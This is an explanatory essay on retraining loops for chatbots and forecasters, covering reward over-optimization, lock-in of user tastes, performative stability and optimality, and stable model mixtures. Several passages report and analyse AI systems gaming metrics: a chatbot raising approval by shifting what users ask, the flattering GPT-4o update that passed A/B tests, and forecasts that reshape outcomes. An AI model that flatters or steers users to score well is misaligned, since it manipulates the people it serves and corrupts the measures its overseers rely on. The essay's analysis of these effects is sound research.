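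The 63.2% is a clear difference between the two chatbots, but its cause is uncertain. The "true preferences" came from the frozen Llama, which gave higher ratings to answers it assigned higher probability. A correction based on those preferences favors answers that the original chatbot might have written, so some of the gain could come from changing the chatbot less. A comparison with the original chatbot would have helped to settle this, but the published comparisons don't include one. They also don't show that ordinary training made the original chatbot worse.

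A company could use only the version without access to true preferences, and the evidence for it is weak. The p-value of 0.029 comes from testing only whether the corrected chatbot is better. Testing for a difference in either direction would give about 0.057. Each method also had only one training run, so another random seed might change the result.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues ran fewer rounds but trained much longer in each. Their chatbot was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. In each round, the chatbot wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and this reward model chose between them. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices and then trained the chatbot against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every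 configuration except one, which had four.

Because the judge could score any answer, the gap between the small reward model's scores and the judge's gave a direct measure of over-optimization. In the first round, the judge's scores eventually collapsed below zero as the chatbot moved away from its starting point. By the fourth round, the judge's scores stayed positive at the same distance from the start. The gap shrank with each round, although the gains flattened after about three rounds and a small gap remained.

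Training the reward model on the pooled preferences from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest preferences, or a constant-size sample from all rounds, also helped, but less. Averaging the reward models from several rounds did not match pooling when the models had 70 million parameters, though some ways of combining them came close at 160 million.

The experiment offers some support for the difference between fixed and moving references. When the researchers restarted the chatbot from the original fine-tuned model each round, it improved every time. When they continued from the latest chatbot, which also made that chatbot the KL reference, it over-optimized again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average score from the judge at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. However, the KL penalty was so light (c = 0.0001) that the starting point probably mattered more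 than the reference. Long training had also made the chatbot's answers less varied, which left it fewer alternatives to learn from.

### What separates the two findings

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the chatbot experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, only the reward model's final layer was trained, using only new comparisons, and the chatbot continued from its previous state. In the most successful setup by Wolf and colleagues, the whole reward model was trained on every past comparison, and the chatbot started afresh each round. The simulations by Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these differences matter, since ordinary training did much better with a larger reward model or a complete history. A loop seems most likely to preserve its errors when the reward model is too simple to represent them or is no longer trained on the ratings that exposed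 them.

Wolf and colleagues compare later rounds with earlier ones, while Gauthier and colleagues compare ordinary training with a corrected version that includes the steering term. Ordinary retraining could therefore reduce over-optimization every round and still end up worse than the corrected version.

Meta's experience suggests that one bad round of training need not make the next one bad. Nie and colleagues report that version 12 of the character model had a reward-model win rate of 70.7% against its predecessor on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. In a live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded it had over-optimized the reward model and decided to keep such win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. Engagement rose again with the next three versions. However, trained annotators supplied the main reward signal, and engagement doesn't measure whether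 the answers improved in other ways.

Wolf and colleagues keep the judge's preferences fixed, as do Gauthier and colleagues, so neither paper tests the user effect. In the example with answers A and B, the response k could come from errors in the reward model or from changes in people. With a fixed judge, it can come only from the errors. Enough data and a large enough reward model can then drive k towards zero, because a reward model that is right about every answer does not need to change when the chatbot does.

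If people adapt to the chatbot, k can stay positive even when the reward model predicts their ratings perfectly. Pooling old ratings would then slow the loop by giving weight to tastes that people had before the latest release, but it would also make the reward model less accurate at predicting current users' ratings.

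## The case that the loop settles in the wrong place

A loop can meet every condition for convergence and still end at a bad model. Performative stability only means that no other model would fit the current data better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the only stable model in a loop can have the highest loss of any available model when each is judged on the data it produces.

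### Converging to the worst model

In their example, the data consist of one number z, which always equals εθ, and the loss is ½γθ² − βθz. Retraining takes z as given, so the best fit is θ = βz/γ, and each round multiplies θ by εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, as the convergence theorem requires, θ shrinks towards 0, the only stable model. But a model's loss on its own data is

(½γ − εβ)θ².

If ε is above γ/(2β), the factor in brackets is negative, so the loss is highest at θ = 0. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

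Suppose that β and γ are both 1, ε is 0.75 and the first model is at θ = 1. The next three models are at 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42. Each model's loss on its own data rises, from −0.25 for the first to −0.14, −0.08 and −0.04 for the next three. Each release is worse than the one before, even though it was the best fit to the data the company had. The gap between the stable model and the best one grows without limit as the allowed range of θ widens. The earlier bound on the distance between stable and optimal models still holds, but it is too loose to rule anything out.

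With these numbers, the loss equals ½(θ − z)² − ½z². The first term is ordinary squared error. The second depends only on the data, so it has no effect on retraining. At θ = 0 the model predicts z perfectly, so 0 would be the best model as well as the stable one if only squared error mattered. It is the worst only because this loss also rewards a large z. A company that cares how its chatbot affects people, such as whether they learn anything from it, has a similar term in its goals, and fitting each model to the previous one's data does nothing to improve that term.

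Miller and colleagues proved that when the influence is below γ/(2β), the loss of each model on its own data forms a single bowl, so a company could search for the optimum directly. The result also requires that data from a model halfway between two others be no harder to fit, for any given model, than an equal mixture of the two models' data (and likewise for other proportions). In some loops the loss keeps this shape however strong the influence is. One of their examples is an election forecast that shifts the final margin in proportion to the model's parameters.

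A forecast can also be stable and useless without an unusual loss function. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers forecasts that affect outcomes but not the features used to make them. He proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even if outcomes jump in response to them. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Such predictions are performatively stable, but they can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest loss of any model.

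The simplest example is a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose a school announces each student's chance of graduating, and whatever it announces becomes the student's true chance. A forecast of 50% for everyone is then perfectly calibrated, and retraining doesn't change it. Its squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here, while a forecast of 0% or 100% has no error.

The gap between the stable and optimal models depends on how the model changes its data. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that, for a simple regression problem, retraining reaches the optimum if deployment only shifts the mean of the data. If deployment also changes the spread of the data, as in the coin example, a gap remains.

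### Tastes that follow the model

Wei and colleagues study a loop in which users pick the next model's training data and come to like what the model produces. This loop is a reason to expect chatbots in particular to settle at bad endpoints.

A user's chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^(τr), where r measures how well the candidate matches the user's tastes, from −1 to 1, and τ is the sharpness of choice. At τ = 1, users are about 2.7 times as likely to pick a perfect match as a candidate with r = 0. At τ = 5, they are about 148 times as likely.

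If users choose from many candidates and the company trains only on their picks, the log-odds of answer A against answer B rise each round by τ times A's lead in r. This is the same update as training on ratings with the previous release as the reference, except that τ replaces 1/c. If A's lead stays constant, its odds keep growing until A is the only answer left.

If users' tastes follow the model, one answer can come to dominate even though it is no better than the other. Suppose that A and B have nothing in common, users start out indifferent and τ is 1. By accident, the first model gives A 55% of the time. If tastes move a tenth of the way towards the model's output each round, A's share reaches 67% after 10 rounds and passes 95% in round 19. If the first model had instead given A 45% of the time, B's share would have grown in the same way.

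The example above is a case of lock-in. Wei and colleagues proved that without outside data, every possible answer has an equilibrium in which the model gives only that answer and users' tastes match it completely. They also proved that the loop converges to such an equilibrium from any start close enough to it. If the answers have nothing in common, the proof applies only when one answer already makes up more than 87.5% of the output and users' tastes nearly match it. A much smaller lead was enough in the example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee lock-in for every slight early favourite.

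Giving users more candidates to choose from speeds up lock-in, because the set is more likely to include a close match. An exception is when two answers look identical to users, as when a wrong answer reads exactly like the right one. Users' picks then can't push the model towards either answer, and how often it gives each one can drift.

One weakness of the model is that the users in it have no lasting preferences of their own. Their starting preferences fade at a fixed rate, and everything that replaces them comes from the language model. People who also read books and talk to each other presumably keep some preferences that did not come from a language model.

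### How much outside data prevents lock-in

In Hardt's language-model loop, any fixed share of outside text is enough for the model to converge to real text. But picking among the model's outputs exaggerates its existing leanings, so the company needs enough outside data to cancel the exaggeration.

Let q be the share of training data that comes from users' picks, with the rest from a fixed reference set. Wei and colleagues proved that the loop has exactly one equilibrium, and reaches it from any starting point, if

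q × (4e^(2τ) + (2 + 4τ)e^(4τ)) < 1.

This condition is very strict, because the exponentials come from assuming the worst case at several steps of the proof. The case of two unrelated answers shows roughly how far it could be loosened. Suppose that users choose from many candidates, the reference set is half A and half B, and A's share is ½ + u for some small lead u. Once tastes have caught up with the output, A's lead in r is 2u. Users' picks then raise the lead in shares from u to about (1 + τ/2)u, and mixing in the reference data multiplies it by q. The lead grows if q(1 + τ/2) is above 1 and shrinks to zero if it is below 1, so the exact limit on q in this case is 2/(2 + τ).

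| Sharpness τ | Share of picks the theorem allows | Exact limit with two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.3% | 67% |
| 2.5 | Below 1 in 260,000 | 44% |
| 5 | Below about 1 in ten billion | 29% |

At τ = 0, people pick at random and the exact limit rises to 100%, which agrees with Hardt.

With too little reference data, lock-in is milder but just as accidental. If τ is 5 and half the data are picks, the answer with the early lead ends up at 73% instead of 100%, but which answer has that lead still depends on the first model.

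### The experiments

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each round the generator made 10,000 images, simulated users picked 5,000 with τ = 5, and the researchers fine-tuned the generator for 1,000 steps. When the users initially preferred airplanes and the generator trained only on their picks, airplanes went from about 10% of its output to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate the output when the users initially preferred cats.

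The researchers then repeated both runs with real photographs, spread evenly over the classes, as 90% of the training data. The output stayed close to uniform whichever taste the users started with. Picks made up the other 10%, about a billion times the share the theorem allows at τ = 5. The theorem therefore can't explain why these runs were stable, though their stability is unsurprising given the two-answer calculation.

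Neither pair of runs is a strong test of changing tastes. The users who got airplanes had wanted airplanes from the start, so airplanes would have taken over even if tastes never changed. Tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output each round, so more than 80% of the starting tastes remained after 20 rounds. In the runs with 90% real photographs, perfect retraining would have kept airplanes to at most 19% of the output, whatever the users picked. Those runs show that a large body of fixed data keeps the output from moving far, but they were too short to show whether users with different initial tastes would end up with the same tastes.

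Faster-changing tastes can cause lock-in, but they can also delay it. When the researchers let tastes move 30% of the way each round, airplanes took over more slowly because users at first came to like the generator's even mixture, which weakened their preference for airplanes. The growing number of airplanes later restored that preference.

The generator also changed much more slowly than the equations predict. With perfect retraining, airplanes would have reached about 94% after a single round. The change was probably slower because short fine-tuning moves the generator only part of the way to the new data.

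The same thing happened with text when the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on news stories about four topics. When the training data consisted only of picks by users who preferred sports, sports stories exceeded 90% of the output by round 10. Users who preferred science and technology got those stories instead. Reference data again reduced the concentration, but less than the theory predicts. When 90% of the training data was reference data split evenly among the topics, world news should have made up at least 22.5% of the output, but it made up about 12%. Even without any picks, GPT-2 did not reproduce the even split it was trained on. A company that used the theory to decide how much reference data to buy could therefore buy too little.

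The content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. In another CIFAR-10 run, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. A reference set spread evenly across the classes failed for all four when it made up half the training data, but a set consisting almost entirely of those four succeeded at only a third. The method works equally well for whatever its user chooses to preserve, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could use it to filter out particular content.

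*NOVA* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that search for new knowledge. If such a system retrains only on results it has already accepted, it can stop producing an idea it originally had some chance of finding. Retraining anchored to a persistent base distribution avoids this.

### Too little exploration

A loop can also go wrong when nobody's tastes change and the company wants exactly what its users want. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues study a simplified model of this favourable case. Users adapt their behaviour strategically, their prompts only partly reveal what they want, and the company retrains greedily, meaning it always uses what looks best on the data so far and never tries an alternative just to learn about it.

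They find that in every instance of their model, there is some chance that the system stalls at an outcome worse than the best equilibrium. In some instances, it can also converge to an outcome strictly worse than the one it started from.

A few unlucky early trials could cause stalling. Suppose that 70% of users would like one style of answer and 60% would like another, and that the company first tries each style on five users. There is a 16% chance that at most two of the five like the better style. A greedy company would then probably drop that style for good, because the other style's approval rate would settle near 60%, above the 40% or less recorded for the better one. More retraining wouldn't help, because the company would no longer be collecting data on the style it dropped.

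Deterioration is more surprising, because if users and the company took turns making the best possible response to each other with full information, their shared payoff could never fall. It can fall if, for example, they act on misleading data or change at the same time, and chatbots offer many opportunities for both.

Users can stop exploring too. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, argues that people's early experiences shape how they use a chatbot and may leave them with habits that serve them poorly. Someone who gets a mediocre summary from a vague prompt may decide that the AI can't do better, when a different prompt would have worked. The company then sees many vague prompts and few of the better ones. However, the logs contain no user feedback, so they can't show whether people stopped exploring because they were satisfied.

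This also makes it harder for a company to notice that it is stuck. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that an A/B test can miss an improvement on tasks that users haven't yet learned to bring to the chatbot. If a model has become good at checking contracts, for example, the test won't detect this from users who gave up asking about contracts a year ago.

Competition between platforms doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a market where each user chooses the platform that serves them best. It shows that a platform that learns only from its own users can overspecialize and converge to an arbitrarily poor model, even though good models exist.

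### Whether performative optimality is a better goal

Performative optimality is the obvious replacement if stability is the wrong goal, but it lets a model score well by changing the world instead of predicting it.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, make this precise for yes-or-no outcomes. If the forecast is f and the true chance after its release is p, the expected squared error is

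(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is the uncertainty of the outcome, which is largest at p = ½. Ordinary retraining reduces only the first term, while a performatively optimal model may have a larger error if its forecasts make the outcome less uncertain.

The coin example fits this exactly. The stable model has an error term of zero and an outcome uncertainty of 0.1875. The optimal model has an error term of 0.0044 but reduces the uncertainty to 0.1789.

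With stronger feedback, the optimal forecast can be absurd. Suppose a treatment would help 51% of patients, but a placebo effect makes the actual rate the average of 51% and the doctor's forecast. An honest forecast of 51% would match the actual rate. The performatively optimal forecast is 100%, which raises the actual rate to 75.5% and lowers the expected loss by about 2%. Making the outcome more certain in either direction can lower the loss, so if the treatment would have helped 49% of patients, the optimal forecast is 0%, which reduces the actual rate to 24.5%.

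Optimizing for performative accuracy doesn't always have larger side effects than naive forecasting. Under negative feedback, as with traffic forecasts, Tsoy and colleagues find that a naive forecast is more biased than the optimal one and moves the outcome further from where it would otherwise have been. This result is for the single-release version of their model, starting from equilibrium.

A chatbot could also score better by changing what its users ask instead of improving its answers. Suppose people like 90% of a chatbot's answers to easy questions and 50% of its answers to hard ones. If half the questions are hard, its approval is 70%. If people stop asking some of the hard questions, so that only a fifth of all questions are hard, approval rises to 82% although no answer has improved. *When Both Sides Adapt* warns about this effect in A/B tests, where a model can raise its average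 score by changing which prompts people send.

*Joint Scoring Rules*, a 2024 paper on AI systems built to make predictions, gives an extreme example of the worry, noting that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one. It also raises a less dramatic problem, which is that optimal forecasts usually aren't stable on reflection. The optimal coin model, for instance, overstates the chance of heads, so anyone who knew how the coin responded would want to correct the forecast. That makes such forecasts poor guides for decisions.

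Ordinary retraining doesn't select for this kind of advantage. But *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that it could still arise if developers improve powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates. An A/B test is one such process, and it scores each candidate on the behaviour of the people who use that candidate, as the definition of performative optimality requires. A company that repeatedly launches the winner is therefore searching, roughly, for the performative optimum of whatever the test measures. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o passed this kind of test. The search covers only the candidates that the company builds and the reactions that appear during the test, so a habit that takes a year to form would have little effect on the result.

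A company's performative power measures how far it can change people's behaviour through its predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with a lot of this power can move populations towards whatever is most profitable.

Defenders of performative optimality can reply that these objections apply to the choice of loss, not to performative optimality. People often make predictions to change the outcome. A doctor, for example, predicts heart disease to prevent it. Perdomo observes that a loss can score the outcome itself instead of the accuracy of the forecast. If the loss counts cases of disease, the optimal model is the one that prevents the most. In the placebo example, a forecast of 0% would never be optimal under a loss based on the number of recoveries.

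This reply is right but incomplete. It also applies to Miller and colleagues' example, where the stable model is worst only under a loss that rewards a large z. But it makes the choice of loss much more important. A mistaken loss does limited damage if the company only fits models to existing data, but if the company also optimizes the model's effect on people, it will push them towards whatever the loss mistakenly rewards.

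Finding the optimum also takes knowledge that companies mostly lack. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how the data respond to different models, then choosing the model that does best under that estimate. They prove that this works efficiently when deployment shifts the data by a fixed linear function of the model's parameters. A chatbot company would have to estimate how millions of people would change after months with a model it hasn't released, and it would need a measure of whether the change was good for them. Thumbs-up ratings can't serve as that measure if the chatbot has changed what people like.

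## The case for asking for a weaker kind of stability

Farina and Perdomo drop every condition on how people respond to a model. In exchange, they let the company pick at random which of several models to serve, and they require only that no single model would have done better on average.

### What a stable mixture is

Suppose that a company draws a model θ from a mixture μ for each user, and the user responds to that particular model. The company then pools everyone's data. The mixture is stable if, for every single model φ,

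E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; φ)], with θ drawn from μ and z drawn from D(θ).

The left side scores each model on the data of the users who received it. The right side scores a single alternative model, φ, on the data of all users. If the mixture contains only one model, this is the ordinary definition of performative stability. The stability gap is the amount by which the best alternative model outperforms the mixture. The theorems guarantee that this gap is small, but not that it is zero.

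The threshold example has no single stable model because the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Serving two predictions very close to ½, one on each side, works. Serving 0 and 1 half the time each doesn't, because both predictions are always wrong. In each row of the table, half the pooled outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best challenger is ½.

| Predictions served equally often | Mixture's average loss | Loss of the challenger ½ | Gap |
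|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.2601 | 0.25 | 0.0101 |

The company can make the gap as small as it likes but never zero, since only predictions strictly below ½ produce an outcome of 1.

Mixtures with an arbitrarily small gap exist for every continuous, convex loss on a bounded range of parameters. If the company knew which challenger it would face, it could deploy that model and tie. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that even if the company has to choose first, there is a single mixture that does at least as well as every challenger, to within any chosen margin.

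### No-regret retraining

The company doesn't have to design the mixture. Its regret after T deployments is the total loss of the models it deployed, minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. A no-regret method makes the regret per deployment shrink towards zero even if an opponent picks each data point after seeing the model, which is the worst that users reacting to the model could do.

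Farina and Perdomo prove that if the company draws at random from the T models it has deployed, the expected stability gap is at most the regret divided by T. The proof is short because regret and the gap are both based on nearly the same comparison, between each model on its own data and one model on all the data. Regret is computed from the data points that arrived, while the gap is computed from averages over D(θ), and the differences cancel in expectation.

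For a strongly convex loss, one no-regret method is to retrain on all the data collected so far. In the threshold example, starting from 1, this produces the predictions 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½. An equal mixture of the deployed models has a gap of 0.19 after 10 deployments, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. Keeping old data stops the predictions from alternating between 0 and 1 here, although it made corrections extremely slow in Hardt's language-model loop.

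Gradient descent with shrinking steps is also a no-regret method, and it doesn't require the loss to be curved or free of kinks. After T deployments, its gap is at most 1.5S/√T, where S is the steepest slope of the loss times the width of the parameter range. If S is 1, reaching a gap of 1% takes up to 22,500 deployments.

The same argument covers several companies whose models affect each other's data. In earlier results, the condition for convergence became stricter with each additional company. With four identical companies, εβ/γ had to be below ½, compared with 1 for a single company. If every company uses a no-regret method, the history of their joint deployments is stable for any number of companies, meaning that none of them would have done much better with one fixed model.

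### Fewer deployments by bisection

In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo reduced the number of deployments to about d × log(1/accuracy) for a model with d parameters, up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Here, accuracy is the largest gap the company will accept.

With one parameter, the method is bisection. In the threshold example, the company first deploys ½ and observes an outcome of 0. Every prediction above ½ would have done worse on these data, so the company discards the upper half of the range and deploys ¼. The outcome is now 1, which rules out everything below ¼. The next deployments are ⅜, 7/16, 15/32 and 31/64. After these six deployments in total, an equal mixture of ½ and 31/64 has a gap of about 0.008. Retraining on all past data takes about 280 deployments to bring the gap below 0.01.

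With more parameters, the company cuts the remaining region with a flat surface through the deployed model, at right angles to the average gradient. Because the loss is convex, no challenger on the uphill side can beat the deployed model on that model's own data. Once the region is small enough, each challenger has at least one deployed model that it can't beat by more than the accepted margin. Without deploying anything else, the company can then calculate how often to serve each model so that no challenger beats the mixture. The factor d appears because halving the region's width in all d directions divides its volume by 2ᵈ, and each cut removes only a limited share of the volume.

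*Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) had already extracted mixtures from a shrinking region, but it used the ellipsoid algorithm, which needs about d² × log(1/accuracy) steps, where d is the number of parameters. For ten parameters and 1% accuracy, that is about 460 steps, compared with 46 for the newer method, ignoring constant factors.

At high accuracy, no method can do much better. Farina and Perdomo construct a loop in which each deployment reveals only the height and slope of a hidden convex function at one point. The average of any stable mixture must lie near the function's minimum, so known limits on how quickly a minimum can be found also limit how few deployments are enough. The number of deployments required is at least proportional to the smaller of 1/accuracy² and d × log(1/accuracy). This bound holds only for accuracies finer than roughly 1/d.

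### Averaging the mixture into one model

Serving dozens of models is awkward, so a company would usually prefer to average their parameters and deploy the result. Averaging fails in the threshold example. The average of ½ and 31/64 is about 0.492. Deploying that prediction leads to an outcome of 1, and a model that predicted 1 would have no loss on those data.

Averaging does work under the original theorem's conditions, even if εβ/γ equals 1 rather than being below it. Farina and Perdomo prove that the average is then a single model whose stability gap is no larger than the accepted margin. Their proof requires the mixture to meet a slightly stricter condition, stated in terms of gradients. The bisection method can guarantee that condition if it collects enough data.

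So under those conditions, the company loses little by looking for a mixture first, and it can save time when εβ/γ is just below 1, where ordinary retraining is very slow. The number of deployments that bisection needs doesn't depend on how close the ratio is to 1. Above 1, the company may be left with a mixture that it can't collapse into a single model, which is to be expected because a single stable model can be hard to find there.

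### Applying this to a chatbot

All of these results need a convex loss, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. Without convexity, even mixtures can fail. In a counterexample from Farina and Perdomo, the outcome always equals the prediction θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², where z is the outcome. The loss falls as the prediction moves away from the outcome, so every deployed model has the highest possible loss, 1, on the data it produces. On any mixture's data, predicting either 0 or 1 would give an average loss of at most ¾, so the gap is always at least ¼. The example rules out a guarantee for all nonconvex losses, but it isn't evidence that a chatbot's loss behaves this way, since no company would choose such a loss.

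The number of deployments would be prohibitive even if the loss were convex. For a billion parameters and 1% accuracy, bisection needs about 4.6 billion deployments, ignoring constant factors. The older gradient method needs far fewer, because its bound of 22,500 doesn't depend on d (though S could well be much larger than 1 for a network of that size). A company that releases three dozen models a year would still need more than 600 years to make 22,500 deployments. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its Composer model on user interactions about every five hours, and at that pace they would take about 13 years. We don't know whether another method could reach 1% accuracy in fewer deployments, because for a billion parameters the lower bound applies only to accuracies finer than about one in a billion.

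Retraining only a small part of the system is more realistic. With ten adjustable parameters, the estimate is 46 deployments, which would take over a year at three dozen releases a year, or about ten days at Cursor's pace. That estimate is optimistic, since the fuller formula gives about 80 with its scale constants set to 1, and that number still has to be multiplied by a constant the paper doesn't state.

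Ten parameters may be enough to matter. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers with reinforcement learning and raised the accuracy of a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised accuracy to only 83%. But these 13 numbers change weights throughout the network, so the loss is still not convex.

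A company could make the loss convex by freezing the network and training only ten numbers, each of which scales a fixed adjustment to the tokens' scores just before the model turns those scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy is convex in these numbers. However, adjusting them would probably give the company less control over the chatbot than changing the network itself, and the guarantee would cover only those ten numbers.

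A deployment in the theorem also doesn't have to be a full release. The company could run an A/B test that collects enough responses to estimate the average gradient under the trial model. With the scale constants again at 1, the proof requires over 20 million responses per deployment at 1% accuracy and 95% confidence, or roughly 9,000 if the loss is strongly convex. A popular chatbot could supply either number. It would be harder to run the test long enough for people's reactions to the model to appear.

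### Whether companies already serve a mixture

ChatGPT offers several models at once, but this only loosely resembles a mixture because users often choose their model, whereas the theory assumes that the company assigns models at random. Each model's data therefore come from the kind of people who prefer it. The company would also have to keep serving each model in the calculated proportion. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company retired o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in May as part of phasing out older models with limited use. Removing one model can undo a stable mixture. If the company in the threshold example retired 31/64 and kept only ½, the gap would rise from 0.008 to 0.25.

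Farina and Perdomo also prove a version that doesn't require old models to stay in service. It applies to the sequence of releases, and people's responses may depend on every model released so far. If the company retrains with a no-regret method, no single model would have had a much lower average loss over the whole history. This version fits chatbots better than the original theorem does, because it allows for habits that users picked up from earlier models. However, it covers only past releases, so it doesn't give the company a mixture to serve from now on. The comparison with other models also uses the data that actually arrived, not what people would have done if the company had released one of those models instead.

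The claim that no-regret methods prevent runaway loops also needs qualifying, because the theorems assume a bounded range of parameters. In the one-line model with m = 1.2 and a = 1, suppose predictions must lie between −10 and 10. If the company deploys 10, the average outcome is 13, and 10 is the closest allowed prediction. A loop that has run to its limit therefore counts as stable. A chatbot locked in to an accidental early favorite also counts as stable, since any single stable model is also a stable mixture.

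### What the average leaves open for one user

In the threshold example, every user of the near-stable mixture gets a forecast of about ½, but every outcome is either 0 or 1, so no user gets a good forecast. The company knows which model each person received, and with that information it could predict every outcome perfectly. If it retrained separately on each model's users, it would predict 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and the alternation could start again. The mixture removes the reason to retrain only as long as the company pools its data and fits one model to everyone.

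Something similar could happen with a chatbot if people who get slightly short answers start asking for more detail and people who get slightly long ones start asking for less. A mixture of the two styles might then be stable on the pooled data even though every user wanted something different from what they got.

Perdomo offers partial protection in his earlier work on forecasts that affect outcomes. His method, which also randomizes, makes the forecasts correct on average, both overall and within each group on a list chosen in advance, such as smokers over 60. A long list requires little extra data, because the sampling error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. But the result covers forecasts of a single number, not written answers, and a person whose reactions differ from those of every listed group still has no guarantee.

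## How strongly users and ratings respond to a new model

Much of the disagreement about chatbots is about how people respond when one model replaces another. The original theorem requires a weak response, Hardt's result can allow a strong one, and stable mixtures can exist even when the response is abrupt. The direction of the response also matters. If repeated retraining doesn't settle, a response that reinforces each change makes the changes grow, while one that opposes each change makes the model oscillate. No chatbot company appears to have published a measurement of either the strength or the direction. The closest evidence, from experiments with image generators, search engines and writing assistants, suggests that people can respond strongly and within minutes.

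### What a company would have to compare

Comparing logs from before and after a release isn't enough to measure the new model's effect on prompts, because prompts also change for other reasons. When a company replaces its chatbot in early September, students are also going back to school, some users are leaving and others joining, and the news is changing.

The company can solve most of this problem by randomly giving half its users the old model and half the new one over the same weeks. News, season and ordinary turnover then affect both groups equally, so any difference in prompts, follow-up questions or ratings comes from the model or from chance. Users who quit because of the new model should count as part of the response, since their departure changes the data.

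The company can then separate the user effect from the direct effect by swapping one thing at a time between the groups. If both groups rate the same set of answers and the ratings differ, the people have changed. If the company runs both groups' prompts through the same model, any difference between the answers comes from the prompts. Follow-up questions are harder to swap because each one responds to a particular answer.

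Even a perfect experiment of this kind wouldn't measure ε, which is the largest shift in the data per unit of parameter change over all pairs of models. The experiment covers only one pair, so it gives at best a lower bound, which could rule out a small ε but not establish one. Suppose the distance between two prompts is the number of words someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. If the new model makes prompts five words longer on average, the earth mover's distance between the two groups' prompts is at least 5. Dividing 5 by the distance between the models' parameters gives a lower bound on ε, but another pair of models might have a much larger ratio.

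### What people ask, click and write

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, ran almost exactly this comparison on image generators. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts. Participants did not know which one they had. Each person made at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image, and the best fifth of participants received a bonus.

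People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2 did, and the gap grew over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

The researchers then ran the old prompts through DALL-E 3, which brought the images 0.0084 closer to the target on a scale where 1 means identical. The prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3 added another 0.0079. So roughly half of the improvement came from the users, although the p-value of 0.024 implies that their part could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015. The new prompts did not significantly improve the images when the researchers ran them through DALL-E 2.

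This is a clean measurement of a user effect on prompts, for one pair of models and one session of under half an hour. It doesn't show whether a new model changes what people want, because everyone had to copy a given picture. It also doesn't provide a value for ε, because Jahani and colleagues measured the quality of the images, not the distance between the two collections of prompts. The response also depended on GPT-4's rewriting, which removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, so a company that changes such a feature and its model at the same time can't tell which of them changed its users' behavior.

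A shift to longer prompts counts towards ε but not towards the response coefficient b. Hardt's result already allows for changes in which prompts appear, so b includes only changes in the outcome for the same prompt.

Clicks on search results are closer to b, because the ranking changes what people choose for the same query. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. Over five months, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google. When it swapped the top two results, the share of clicks on Google's original top result fell from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third results cut clicks on the original top result by more than half.

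The top result got the most clicks on average in every arrangement the researchers tried, so a search engine that retrained by moving the most-clicked result to the top would tend to keep whatever order it started with. The researchers describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. This is evidence for the kind of failure in the earlier example of two videos, where position mattered so much that either order was stable. Quality still had some influence, because Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there.

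The experiment measures performative power, here the average change in clicks that a search engine can cause by rearranging its results. *Performative Power* (2022) had derived a similar figure from published data on search advertising. Placing an advertisement in the top slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks each time it was shown, an increase of 21%.

Performative power differs from ε because it doesn't divide by the size of the change in the model. Suppose two search results have scores that differ by 0.001. Raising the lower score by slightly more than that swaps them, and the result that was on top loses 19 percentage points of its clicks. If the scores differ by a millionth, a change a thousand times smaller has the same effect. The performative power is 0.19 in both cases, but no finite ε is large enough for every such pair, however close the scores. As with users who leave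 at different error rates, the total over many queries may still change smoothly.

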